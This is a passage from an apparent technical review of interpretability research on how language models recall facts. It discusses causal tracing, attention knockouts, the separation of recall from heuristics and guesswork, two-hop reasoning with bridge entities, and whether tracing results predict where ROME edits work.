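Direct logit attribution has a related limitation, because it describes the run that took place and not what would happen without a head. The formula holds the scale S fixed, but removing a head changes the final state and therefore the scale. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derived the effect of this change when no other component responds. If S′ is the new scale, then

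change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct contribution

Suppose the answer's logit is 20 and a head contributes 0.5 of it. If removing the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02, the logit changes by 0.40 − 0.51 = −0.11. This drop is much smaller than the 0.5 the head supplied in the original run because the smaller scale magnifies all the remaining contributions.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of the self-repair they measured, and they note that the same mechanism applies to LLaMA's normalisation. Total self-repair varied greatly between tokens, so a head's direct contribution is a poor predictor of how much removing the head would change a particular answer.

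Attribution graphs trace effects through later MLP layers as well as direct contributions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents one for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Its nodes are individual MLP neurons, the numbers inside an MLP layer before its last matrix. The tracing method found 257 high-scoring neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The "Dallas" neurons are in layers 0 and 5, and the "say Austin" neurons are in layers 30 and 31. When the researchers strengthened, weakened or reversed the activations of one group at a time, every group except "state" could change the model's top prediction. For instance, suppressing "Texas"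 made the model name the capital of another state.

These interventions are better evidence than the graph alone, but they cover only 23 hand-picked neurons, a small part of what the method found. *ADAG* (2026) grouped and labelled neurons automatically for the same question and found many weak groups related to other states and their capitals. The probability of "Austin" stayed at about 96% for several of these groups, but was 52.7% for a group labelled "Dallas Texas". Arora and colleagues' tracing also holds the attention weights fixed, so their graph can show how information copied from "Dallas" affects the answer, but not why the heads attended to "Dallas".

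## Correct answers that do not come from recalling the fact

A model can complete a prompt correctly without recalling the fact. For example, it may continue "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" only because the name sounds Swedish. Most of the tracing and knockout experiments use prompts that the model completes correctly, and treat a correct answer as a sign of recall. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, built separate sets of prompts for recall and for other ways of reaching an answer, then checked whether causal tracing and attention knockout give the same results for each set. The paper, which first appeared in 2024, studies GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B and 13B.

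### Three tests and four groups

The first test is whether the prediction completes a fact. It must be the right kind of answer, such as a place for a birthplace, and not a word like "the".

The second test is whether the model is confident. The model receives the same question in several phrasings, such as "was born in" and "is originally from". A prediction counts as confident if it is among the three most likely next tokens for at least five phrasings, and as a guess if it is among them for only one.

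The third test looks for surface cues that could produce the answer without knowledge of the subject. It uses three filters:

- **Overlap:** the answer matches part of the subject's name.
- **Name:** the answer is among the ten most likely tokens after a prompt such as "[name] is a common name in the following country:".
- **Prompt:** the answer is among the ten most likely tokens when "He", "She" or "It" replaces the subject.

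Saynova and colleagues also use the subject's Wikipedia page views in 2019, with a threshold of 1,000, as a rough measure of whether a model could have memorised a fact.

The tests sort prompts into four groups, which together form the PRISM datasets. Each model has its own dataset because models differ in the facts they store and the cues that affect their answers. The table shows the number of prompts for the two Llama models, with the number of distinct facts in brackets.

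| Group | Subjects and predictions | Example from Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Popular subject, confident and correct, no cue found | "Disco Biscuits was created in" → "Philadelphia" | 5,481 (580) | 5,995 (601) |
| Heuristics | Invented subject, confident, one type of cue | "Ha Songmin, who has a citizenship of" → "South" (Korea) | 8,414 (1,960) | 9,224 (2,062) |
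| Guesswork | Less popular subject, not confident | "Milton Wright is originally from" → "Chicago" | 2,917 (2,846) | 2,822 (2,220) |
| Generic text | Wikipedia sentence with no fact to complete | "Walker added an immense amount of material to the" → "original" | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Only the exact recall group requires a correct answer. Milton Wright came from Georgia according to the dataset, and Ha Songmin does not exist. The experiments therefore don't directly show a model using a cue to get a real fact right. They rely on the assumption that the model would work the same way it does for an invented person.

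The name filter also excludes Lindgren from the exact recall group if her name alone suggests Sweden, even if the model can recall where she was born. The group therefore contains fewer answers guessed from names, but it is less typical of the facts a model recalls.

The confidence test builds on earlier work summarised in *Fact and Ideology in the Machine* (Saynova, 2025). A model may place the painter Anne Redpath's death in Edinburgh when the prompt uses "passed away in", but in London when it uses "life ended in". In tests of the first LLaMA models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, larger models were more consistent, although the gains shrank with size. Awkward phrasings and questions with several acceptable answers, such as "Edinburgh" and "Scotland", made the models less consistent. An inconsistent answer can therefore result from the wording as well as from missing knowledge. The threshold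 of five is stricter for some relations than others, since there are five phrasings for a place of birth but 16 for a country of origin.

### How many standard test facts invite shortcuts

Saynova and colleagues applied their checks to the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, the same number that Geva and colleagues used for their knockouts in that model. They found cues in 510 of them: 335 had a prompt cue, 155 a name cue and 20 both. They also found 365 facts that the model was unlikely to have memorised, because their subjects had too few page views. Of these, 172 also had a cue. About 478 facts, or 40%, have a popular subject and no detected cue. Some of these may still be guesses, because the confidence test needs more than one phrasing per fact and CounterFact has only one.

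The count of 510 measures how often a shortcut was available, which may be more often than the model used it. For example, the prompt filter flags "MacApp, a product created by", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Apple". The model may have memorised who made MacApp and also tend to predict "Apple" for products in general. The flags are for GPT-2 XL, and a larger LLaMA model may have memorised more of these facts.

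Causal tracing provides some independent support for the prompt filter. If an answer comes from the rest of the prompt, adding noise to the subject should lower its probability only slightly. Across the 1,209 facts, the relative loss of probability was smaller for those with a prompt cue (a rank correlation of −0.41). For 22 facts, noise raised the answer's probability on average, and 18 of these had a prompt cue. Some prompts nearly determine the answer, such as "professionally plays the sport of ice", which leads to "hockey". Eight others contain the word "not", such as "The expertise of medical association is not in the field of", where the dataset counts "medicine" as correct.

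### Different routes through the model

Saynova and colleagues ran causal tracing on 1,000 prompts from each group and divided each indirect effect by the total effect. They then blocked attention from the answer position in windows of nine layers. The table gives their results for GPT-2 XL.

| Group | Where restoration has the most effect | Loss from blocking the subject | Loss from blocking other tokens |
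|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | MLP layers in the middle of the network, last subject token | 80% | 15% to 45% |
| Heuristics | Several places with similar effects | Little or none | 20% |
| Guesswork | Late layers, answer position | 40% | 50% |
| Generic text | Late layers, answer position | 7% | 50% |

Only exact recall has the clear MLP peak at the last subject token that Meng and colleagues reported. When the model relies on heuristics, the effects at the subject tokens in early and middle layers are about as strong as those at the answer position in late layers. For generic text, the MLP layers at the last subject token have no special role, so causal tracing does not produce the peak for every sentence.

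Causal tracing on Llama 2 7B and 13B supports the same broad conclusions. However, an earlier version of the paper, *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024), reports that for guesswork in the Llama models, the MLP effect at the last subject token was slightly larger than the late effect at the answer position. A moderate effect at the subject therefore cannot distinguish recall from guessing in these models. A guess about where Milton Wright comes from, for example, can still depend on his name.

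The contrast between exact recall and heuristics also has more than one explanation. The exact recall prompts name well-known subjects, while the heuristics prompts name invented ones, such as "Ha Songmin". MLP layers that combine the tokens of a name into a representation of a known person could produce the same contrast without recalling any facts, because the invented names don't match anyone the model learned about in training.

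Saynova and colleagues report knockout results only for GPT-2 XL. Geva and colleagues had measured losses of up to 60% from blocking the subject in that model. Saynova and colleagues found losses of 80% for exact recall and 40% for guesswork, and they suggest that the earlier figure averages over both. They also conclude that exact recall depends less on early information from the relation than Geva and colleagues thought, but the top of their range, 45%, equals the earlier result.

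The subject usually includes the first token of these prompts, and blocking the first token can damage a prediction whatever that token is. But the generic sentences also begin with their subjects, and blocking those subjects caused only a 7% loss. Blocking the first token therefore probably explains little of the 80% loss.

The heuristics result is harder to understand. When the cue is in the prompt, blocking the subject raises the prediction's probability, which is plausible because an unfamiliar name may only distract from the default answer. When the cue is in the name, the prediction should depend on the name, yet blocking the name lowers the probability only slightly. Saynova and colleagues say these small effects need more analysis. Later tokens may have picked up information from the name before the blocked layers. The name filter may also be too loose, since a common country can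 be among the ten most likely answers for almost any name.

### What an average can hide

To test the effect of not separating the groups, Saynova and colleagues traced a mixture of 330 exact recall prompts, 340 heuristics prompts and 330 guesswork prompts in GPT-2 XL. The averaged results showed the familiar peak in the middle MLP layers at the last subject token, although 67% of the prompts came from groups without a clear peak there.

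A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose the three groups are equally large and have these normalised effects:

| Group | Last subject token, middle layers | Answer position, late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 60% | 10% |
| Heuristics | 20% | 20% |
| Guesswork | 10% | 30% |
| Average | 30% | 20% |

The average is highest at the subject, but only exact recall has its highest value there. A researcher who saw only the last row could easily conclude that all the answers depended mainly on the subject's MLP layers.

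Averages of raw probabilities can exaggerate this further. If the noise lowers one answer by 50 percentage points and another by 5, recovering 60% of each loss adds 30 points in the first case and 3 in the second, so the first prompt has ten times as much influence on the average. In the mixed sample, dividing by the total effect weakened the subject's peak. Meng and colleagues' original averages used raw differences in probability, so the facts with the largest losses counted most. Saynova and colleagues do not treat their mixed sample as proof that the original result also came from a mixture.

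The problem also affects comparisons between models. Choe and colleagues tested each model on 100 facts that it completed correctly. If a small model relied on cues for more of its correct answers than a larger one did, their layer profiles could differ even if both recalled facts in the same way. The amount of exact recall does vary. The same procedure found 191 suitable facts for GPT-2 XL and 580 for Llama 2 7B. Separating recalled facts from cued answers in each model before comparing LLaMA with Qwen would show whether the early attention effects in Qwen come from recall.

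### Telling the groups apart from their traces

Saynova and colleagues also trained a neural network with one layer of 50 neurons to identify a prompt's group from its causal trace. Its inputs were the indirect effects in every layer at the first subject token, the last subject token and the last token of the prompt. For each group, they used 750 examples for training and 250 for testing. The network's accuracy was 0.78 for Llama 2 7B and 0.74 for Llama 2 13B, compared with 0.25 for guessing. The table shows the results by true group.

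| True group | Correctly identified, Llama 2 7B | Correctly identified, Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 87% | 81% |
| Heuristics | 66% | 67% |
| Guesswork | 64% | 63% |
| Generic text | 94% | 85% |

The traces carry information about the groups, but they aren't reliable enough to show that a particular answer was recalled. For Llama 2 13B, the network labelled 271 test prompts as exact recall, but 69 of them belonged to other groups, including 49 that were guesses.

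The accuracy may also depend on differences other than the process that produced the answer, such as whether the subject exists. The exact recall group has about nine phrasings per fact in Llama 2 7B. If different phrasings of one fact appeared in both the training and test data, the network could have partly learned to recognise individual facts. A test on new facts would rule this out. The repetition also means that 1,000 exact recall prompts provide less independent evidence than 1,000 prompts about different facts would.

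### Leaky filters and uncertain confidence

The invented subjects test the filters directly, because a model cannot have memorised facts about them. GPT-2 XL still made 1,771 confident predictions for which the filters found no cue, compared with 8,352 that they put in the heuristics group. For example, the model connected "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy, probably because of Arthur Schopenhauer. More than half of the missed cases were about capital cities, which the name filter does not cover.

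Similar cases can end up in the exact recall group. One of its examples for GPT-2 XL is "Shibuya-kei, that was created in", with the answer "Japan". Shibuya-kei is a music genre whose name looks Japanese, but the name filter doesn't remove it because the filter covers only people. The genre's page views make it more likely that the model knows the genre, but they don't show that the model used this knowledge to answer.

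Saynova and colleagues also found that results within the same groups varied with the prediction's probability. The results above come from each group's most probable predictions. Restoring the last token had larger effects among the least probable ones. Part of the contrast between recall and guesswork could therefore reflect how probable the answers were. Park and Jo found the main peak in the same region at every confidence level in LLaMA-3 8B, but they tested only facts the model answered correctly and did not separate recall from shortcuts.

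The three filters do not cover inference. Calderon and colleagues point out that a model may infer a fact it has not stored from related facts that it has. For instance, it could infer a politician's citizenship from the parliament she sat in. Such an answer could be correct and stable across phrasings, with no cue in her name. Calderon and colleagues argue that written reasoning mainly helps models recall stored facts. To separate recall from inference, they check whether reasoning also helps with facts the model has not stored.

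### Questions about famous people

Recent models know a lot about public figures, which makes recall more plausible but does not show that a particular answer came from it. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) found that three models recognised nearly all the public figures it tested, including those in the third with the fewest page views. Their answers about gender and age were more than 97% accurate. The accuracy on gender is weak evidence of recall, since a model can often infer gender from a first name. The models did slightly worse on country of residence, where a person's birthplace, citizenship and home can differ.

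A cue can also be enough to answer Lin and colleagues' multiple-choice questions about real celebrities, for example when only one of the four people is a writer. A high saliency score for "J.K. Rowling" may then reflect the model's knowledge that she is a writer rather than recall of her books.

The invented celebrities avoid much of this problem because Berglund and colleagues paired names with descriptions at random, so a name gives no useful clue to the right description. Lucky guesses are still possible. Suppose that LLaMA-2 7B either recalls an answer or picks at random among the four options. Its 65.3% accuracy on name-to-description questions about people learned name first would then mean that it recalled about 54% of the answers and guessed another 12% correctly, so guesses would make up about 18% of its correct answers. For people learned description first, where its accuracy was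 28.2%, they would make up about 85%. An average over only the correct answers in that condition would therefore mostly reflect guessing.

For real people, a suitable control is an invented person whose name gives the same cue. *When the Text Is Silent* compares answers about a public figure with answers about paired invented names to measure how often models fill gaps in a text from memory. A researcher could adapt this comparison to causal tracing by replacing "Astrid Lindgren" with an invented Swedish name instead of adding noise. If "Sweden" had a probability of 70% for Lindgren and 50% for the invented person, only the 20-point difference would depend on something specific to Lindgren. Both runs would already include the part of the answer that any Swedish name produces, so restoring states from the Lindgren prompt would show where the model uses the information specific to her.

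## Descriptions that must first be turned into an entity

In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the description tokens "the performer of Imagine" replace a name. To answer "Yoko Ono", a model can first identify the performer as John Lennon and then recall whom he married. Researchers call this a two-hop question and Lennon the bridge entity. The multiple-choice questions put to LLaMA-2 contained both names and descriptions, but this prompt never names Lennon, so any trace of him inside the model must come from its parameters.

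A model might also answer correctly without identifying Lennon, by linking Yoko Ono directly with the song or guessing a famous spouse. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tried to exclude such cases in *Hopping Too Late*. They started with 82,020 questions and dropped those that a model answered correctly without the song ("The spouse of the performer is") or without the first relation ("The spouse of Imagine is"). About 71,000 questions remained for each of four LLaMA models. From these, they sampled 379 to 656 questions per model that it answered correctly, and 351 to 595 that it answered incorrectly even though it could recall each fact separately.

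### From "Imagine" to Yoko Ono

The song title is the last word of the description, so its state can combine "performer" and "Imagine". Biran and colleagues used a method called Patchscopes to test whether this state encodes Lennon. They took a second prompt, which lists entities with short explanations, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and ends with a placeholder. They replaced the placeholder's state with the song title's state and let the model continue the text. If the model writes about John Lennon, they count the state as encoding him. They also tested the state at the answer position, "is", for both Lennon and Yoko Ono.

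The table shows how often they decoded each entity and the average layer where it first appeared.

| Model | Model's answer | Bridge entity at end of description | Bridge entity at answer position | Correct answer at answer position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | Right | 56%, layer 8.9 | 41%, layer 15.3 | 73%, layer 16.2 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Wrong | 41%, layer 9.1 | 36%, layer 16.4 | 47%, layer 17.5 |
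| LLaMA-2 13B | Right | 49%, layer 7.7 | 34%, layer 18.2 | 71%, layer 16.9 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | Wrong | 48%, layer 7.4 | 37%, layer 17.9 | 33%, layer 16.9 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | Right | 46%, layer 8.9 | 37%, layer 14.3 | 74%, layer 13.5 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | Wrong | 46%, layer 11.9 | 25%, layer 15.3 | 40%, layer 17.2 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | Right | 63%, layer 27.1 | 46%, layer 35.2 | 86%, layer 30.7 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | Wrong | 57%, layer 29.2 | 46%, layer 34.5 | 50%, layer 35.9 |

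When LLaMA-3 8B answers correctly, the bridge entity appears at the end of the description around layer 9 of 32, and the answer appears at the answer position around layer 14. The order is the same in the other three models. To detect information moving between the two positions, Biran and colleagues blocked "is" from attending to "Imagine" in windows of seven layers, and also looked for Lennon at "is" with Patchscopes and vocabulary projections. At least one of the three methods detected this movement in 78% to 90% of the correctly answered questions, first around layer 10 in LLaMA-3 8B. These percentages combine all three methods, so they do not measure how often blocking attention alone changed the answer.

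In three of the four models, Lennon appears at the answer position later on average than Yoko Ono does. The averages cover different questions, so they do not establish the order within any one question, but they raise the possibility that "is" often receives something closer to the answer than to Lennon. The word "spouse" comes before "Imagine", so the model could take both steps at "Imagine" and pass on "Yoko Ono". *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found some support for this in LLaMA-3 8B. On two-hop questions, the bridge entity could be decoded at an average layer of 4.6 and the answer at 5.2, both at the last token of the named starting entity (here "Imagine").

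These layers are much earlier than layer 8.9 in the same model, so the numbers depend heavily on the questions and the procedure. Liu and colleagues also warn that Patchscopes gives noisy text for early layers. The copied state also passes through more layers during decoding, so the model may identify "the performer of Imagine" as Lennon only then. Lennon may therefore be decodable from a layer before the original run has identified him.

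The expected order does not hold in longer chains. For questions with four hops, the final answer was decodable at the last token around layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity was decodable at the starting entity (layer 5.6). Liu and colleagues interpret this as early, intuition-like recall of a likely answer. Four relations in a row may leave only a few common countries or languages as candidates, which would make the answer easy to guess. In LLaMA-3 8B, inserting corrupted states at the last tokens did much less damage than inserting them at the starting entity, so the early guess probably does not determine most answers.

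### Measuring each step by itself

In an earlier experiment, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*) measured the two steps without requiring the model to answer correctly. They ran 45,595 prompts, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", through LLaMA-2 7B, 13B and 70B. They projected the state at the end of the description onto the vocabulary and took the log-probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder" as an entity recall score. Then they replaced the song with one by someone else, such as "Thriller", and checked whether the score for Stevie Wonder was higher with "Superstition".

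By chance, it would be higher half the time. At the best layer, it was higher for 71% of prompts in the 7B model, 72% in the 13B model and 78% in the 70B model. Changing the relation instead, to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'", gave 63%, 64% and 76%.

The 71% comes from layer 31, the last layer of the 7B model when counting from zero. No later position can use that state, so it cannot help the model find Stevie Wonder's mother. It only reflects how likely the model is to write "Stevie" immediately after the description. The 63% for changed relations comes from layer 20, where the answer position can still use the result.

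For the second step, Yang and colleagues compared the model's predictions for the two-hop prompt with those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is":

consistency = −½ H(p₂, p₁) − ½ H(p₁, p₂)

Here p₂ and p₁ are the two probability distributions over the next token, and H is the cross-entropy, which is larger when the distributions differ more. They calculated whether moving the state at the end of the description slightly in the direction that most increases the entity recall score would increase consistency. It would for 64% of prompts in the 7B model, 65% in the 13B model and 61% in the 70B model. So the larger models were better at the first step but not at the second.

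In the 7B model, both tests succeeded for up to 46% of prompts, compared with 25% by chance. But the tests' separate success rates peaked at 71% and 64%, so both would succeed about 45% of the time even if they were unrelated. This comparison is rough because the peaks come from different layers, but the joint figure adds little evidence that the first step leads to the second. These figures are averages, and success rates varied widely between types of question. When the prompt asked for the president of a country identified by its anthem, the second test succeeded for 82% to 89% of prompts in all three models.

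### Feeding a late state back into an earlier layer

Biran and colleagues suspect that models often identify the bridge entity too late. The lower layers contain facts about Lennon, but if information about him reaches the token "is" only in the middle of the network, the remaining layers may not store whom he married. The researchers tested this with back-patching. They recorded the state at one position in a late layer, ran the same prompt again and put that state into the same position in an earlier layer. For example, if the state after layer 20 replaces the state after layer 8, layers 9 to 20 process it a second time.

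For the questions that each model had answered wrongly, the table shows how many it could answer correctly after back-patching.

| Model | Back-patching at end of description | Back-patching at answer position |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 57% | 58% |

A question counts as corrected if any pair of layers produces the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs, while the 70B model, with 80 layers, has 3,160, which may partly explain its higher correction rate. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that the method is impractical unless someone can choose the layers in advance. A researcher could find out how many corrections come from the second pass through the lower layers by inserting equally large but unrelated states at the same pairs of layers and counting how often the right answer still appears.

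The timing of the first step gives mixed support to the explanation. In LLaMA-3 8B, the bridge entity appeared three layers later for wrong answers than for right ones, and two layers later in the 70B model. In LLaMA-2 7B the difference was only 0.2 layers, and in LLaMA-2 13B the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier for wrong answers.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence from a small eight-layer transformer trained on invented facts. The training data contained every individual fact and some two-hop combinations. The model learned to answer a new two-hop question only if its second fact had also been the second step of a training question. Otherwise accuracy stayed near chance, even though the model could recall that fact when asked for it alone.

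Zhang and colleagues traced the failure to the upper layers. When the model answers a question about a single fact, its lower layers find the answer, so the upper layers learn only to turn it into output. In a two-hop question, the upper layers need a fact about the bridge entity that they have not learned to look up. When they made the upper and lower halves share parameters and ran the model twice, it could answer all types of new two-hop questions. Like back-patching, this lets the same layers look up both facts.

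Something similar may happen in LLaMA-3 8B after finetuning on invented facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that the model failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one from pretraining. Real facts probably appear in many contexts in pretraining text, so the model may be able to retrieve them in more layers.

### When the second relation comes last

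Word order affects what the model can compute at the end of a description. *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) gives the example "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is", where "spouse" comes after the description. Because the causal mask blocks attention to later tokens, the state at "mother" is the same as in "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother is", which the model completes with "Maria". The model can identify Maria at "mother", but it has no information there that the answer should be her husband, Leopold.

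On 568 questions of this kind, in which all three entities were people, LLaMA-2 7B preferred the correct answer in 52.3% of cases and the bridge entity in 42.4%. In the remaining 5.3%, it preferred the answer reached by skipping the first relation, which in the Mozart example would be his own spouse, Constanze.

Yu and colleagues then compared cases where the model answered correctly with cases where it gave the bridge entity. They scored each component of the attention and MLP layers by how much adding it raised the log-probability of the predicted word. The first relation token, "mother", contributed more when the model was wrong. Its upper-layer states already favour "Maria", and when attention passes them to "is" around layer 28, only a few layers remain to look up her husband. Those layers make "Leopold" more likely, but they raise "Maria" even more. A large contribution from the description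 can therefore cause a mistake.

Yu and colleagues' remedy, back attention, lets layer 6 attend to states that higher layers produced in a first pass. On Biran and colleagues' questions, it raised accuracy from 11.5% to 47.8% in LLaMA-3 8B, from 8.8% to 42.7% in LLaMA-3.1 8B and from 6.5% to 37.0% in LLaMA-3.2 3B. For the Mozart question, the added attention mainly brought states from layers 27 to 30 at "mother" into layer 6 at the last position, as the explanation predicts. But Yu and colleagues trained the added parameters and compared against the original models, so some of the improvement may come from the training. A better baseline would add and train the same number of parameters without giving them access to higher layers.

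### Which of the two steps fails

A model can answer a two-hop question incorrectly because it lacks one of the facts, fails to identify the bridge entity within the question, or identifies the entity but fails to recall the second fact about it.

Asking a model separately for each fact behind a two-hop question shows whether it lacks one of them. Liu and colleagues did this for LLaMA-3 8B and found that it gave both facts correctly for 420 (58%) of the 721 two-hop questions it had answered wrongly.

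Decoding the bridge entity helps distinguish between the other two possibilities. In LLaMA-3 8B, Patchscopes decoded this entity at the end of the description in 46% of both right and wrong cases. It decoded the correct answer at the answer position in 74% of right cases but only 40% of wrong ones. LLaMA-2 13B showed a similar pattern. These two models seem to fail mostly after identifying the entity, although LLaMA-3 8B may identify it too late. In LLaMA-2 7B, the bridge entity was decoded in 56% of right cases but 41% of wrong ones, so failing to identify the entity probably causes some of that model's errors.

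An intervention would be more conclusive. In a question that the model gets wrong, a researcher could replace the state at "Imagine" with the state at "Lennon" from "The spouse of John Lennon is". If the model then answers "Yoko Ono", the model had originally failed to produce a usable state for Lennon in time. If it still answers incorrectly, the problem lies in recalling the second fact or in passing it on.

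Recent models still have trouble combining facts from memory when they must answer immediately. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, October 2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning turned off. The models answered only 37% to 64% of two-hop questions correctly, although they knew each individual fact. They answered all two-hop questions correctly when the prompt stated the facts, using entities with invented names and mixing in 16 distracting chains. The models can evidently follow two links, but have difficulty when both are stored in their parameters. This is likely because attention can look up a fact from the prompt in many layers, whereas a fact from the parameters is available only in the layers that store it.

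Large proprietary models have improved at two-hop questions. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, wrote questions that are hard to answer by shortcut, such as which element's atomic number equals a person's age at death. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions, Claude Opus 4 17% and Gemini 3 Pro 46%. Adding meaningless filler after the question, the numbers from 1 to 300, raised the last two scores to 31% and 60%.

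Filler gives a model more positions to compute at but no extra layers, since information can only move upwards through the network at any position. A shortage of layers therefore can't be the only reason these models fail. More training doesn't quickly solve the problem either. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) found that most of its pretrained models scored close to chance on two-hop questions about birth years, although they recalled single facts almost perfectly. The ability began to appear only in the largest runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text.

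### Why a description can matter without much direct flow

If the model combines the information in "the performer of Imagine" at the token "Imagine", the answer position needs to read only that token. Blocking "is" from attending to "performer" may then have no effect, even though changing "performer" to "director" would change the question. Language models combine the pieces of single words in a similar way. In Llama 2 7B, *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found extra attention to a word's earlier pieces in layers 1 and 2. In layers 3 to 17, this attention was lower than in a control group of single-token words.

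Per-token averages like those used for LLaMA-2 make a description's contribution look even smaller when only its last token scores highly. Information can also move to later tokens before it reaches the end of the prompt. In the Mozart question, what the model computes at "mother" can pass to "spouse" and from there to "is", so little flows directly from the description to "is". To test whether the model gathers a description at its last token, a researcher could block "Imagine" from attending to "performer" in the early layers and, in a separate run, block "is" from attending to "performer" in all layers. If only the first block removes the answer, "performer" affects the answer through the state at "Imagine".

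Some models may keep the information spread over the whole description for longer. In *Before the Word*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) gave three small non-LLaMA models descriptions of 200 everyday objects and copied internal states into a prompt that asked for the object's name. Copying the middle-layer states of all the description tokens clearly made the right name more likely, but copying only the state at the last token of the prompt had a weak effect halfway through the network. At that depth, much of the information needed to produce the name was evidently still at the description tokens.

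### Comparing a name and a description fairly

A fair comparison would use two prompts about the same fact and the same person, with the name and the description in the same position. "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" could be paired with "The spouse of the musician John Lennon is". If each word is one token, "the performer of Imagine" and "the musician John Lennon" both have four tokens and end just before "is". "Musician" adds some information about Lennon, so a second version with "the person John Lennon" would show whether that matters.

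The researcher should use only people whom the model can identify from the description and whose spouse it can recall from the name. Very common descriptions should go in a separate group, because a model may treat them almost like names. Greenblatt excluded phrases such as "17th US president" because they so often appear with the person's name, in this case Andrew Johnson.

To measure each phrase's contribution, the researcher could replace the song with one by another performer, and Lennon's name with that performer's name. Both prompts then have the same right answer and the same wrong answer, so the difference between the two answers' logits can be compared directly across prompts. The replacements should also match the originals in length. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) matches length, entity type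 and position. Blocking attention from "is" to the whole phrase would measure how much information flows directly from the phrase to "is", and restoring the original phrase's states one position at a time would show which positions hold its content.

A name and a description may come to represent the same entity at different layers, so the comparison should allow for this. If the state at the name represents Lennon by layer 4 but the state at the description does so only by layer 9, comparing them at layer 6 would favour the name. Copying the state at "Imagine" from each layer into each layer at "Lennon" in the name prompt would show at which layers the description's state can replace the name's. Zhang and colleagues ran a simpler version of this test in their small model, swapping the layer 5 states produced by two descriptions of the same entity. As training continued, more of these swaps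 preserved the correct answer, and accuracy on new two-hop questions rose at about the same time.

In a LLaMA model, the copied state should come from a question about a different fact, such as "The birthplace of the performer of Imagine is". A state from the spouse question might already contain "Yoko Ono", so the copy could succeed even if the model never formed a reusable state for Lennon. States from descriptions of other performers would serve as a control. If only the description of Lennon leads to "Yoko Ono", the model has turned that description into a state that works like his name.

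## Whether finding a contribution finds the stored fact

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared individual facts in GPT-J and found almost no relationship between where causal tracing located a fact and where an edit worked best. Meng and colleagues had used causal tracing to choose which MLP layer to edit, reasoning that if a measurement of contributions locates a stored fact, it should also show where to change that fact.

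### Editing a fact where tracing finds it

They mainly used ROME, the editing method that Meng and colleagues had introduced along with causal tracing. An MLP layer produces its output by multiplying its hidden activations k by a matrix W. ROME replaces W with W + uvᵀ, which gives

(W + uvᵀ)k = Wk + u(v·k)

The vector v makes v·k large for the edited subject and small for others, so the edit adds u mainly when the model processes that subject. The vector u pushes the model towards a new answer. For example, an edit can make the model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden instead of Spain.

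For 652 facts that GPT-J knew, Hase and colleagues made such an edit at nine of the model's 28 layers in turn. They scored each edit by how much of the possible gain in the false answer's probability it achieved:

(P(after) − P(before)) / (1 − P(before))

If the probability of "Sweden" rises from 2% to 99%, the score is 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99. For the same fact and layer, they also used causal tracing to measure how much of the lost probability returned when they restored five neighbouring MLP layers. They used the token with the largest effect.

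At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between tracing effect and editing score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet an edit at layer 6 changed them too.

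ROME's scores were so high that they left little variation to correlate with the tracing results. They averaged 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more to explain, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the edit had to produce the correct answer from a noisy subject, as in causal tracing.

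Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows which states carry information about the fact during a run, while editing shows where changing parameters can alter the answer. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from many other layers.

Suppose that layers 3 and 5 each add 2 to the logit of "Spain" and layer 6 adds nothing. An edit that makes layer 6 add 10 to the logit of "Sweden" changes the answer, although layer 6 held nothing about the university before the edit and the other two layers still raise the logit of "Spain". *KnowledgeDebugger* gives an example consistent with this. Before editing, the first sign of South Africa in the projected states for "Elon Musk was born in" was the token "Cape", ranked eighth at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed his birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the top token at layer 24. The model evidently processed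 the new answer differently from the old one.

### Edits to LLaMA models

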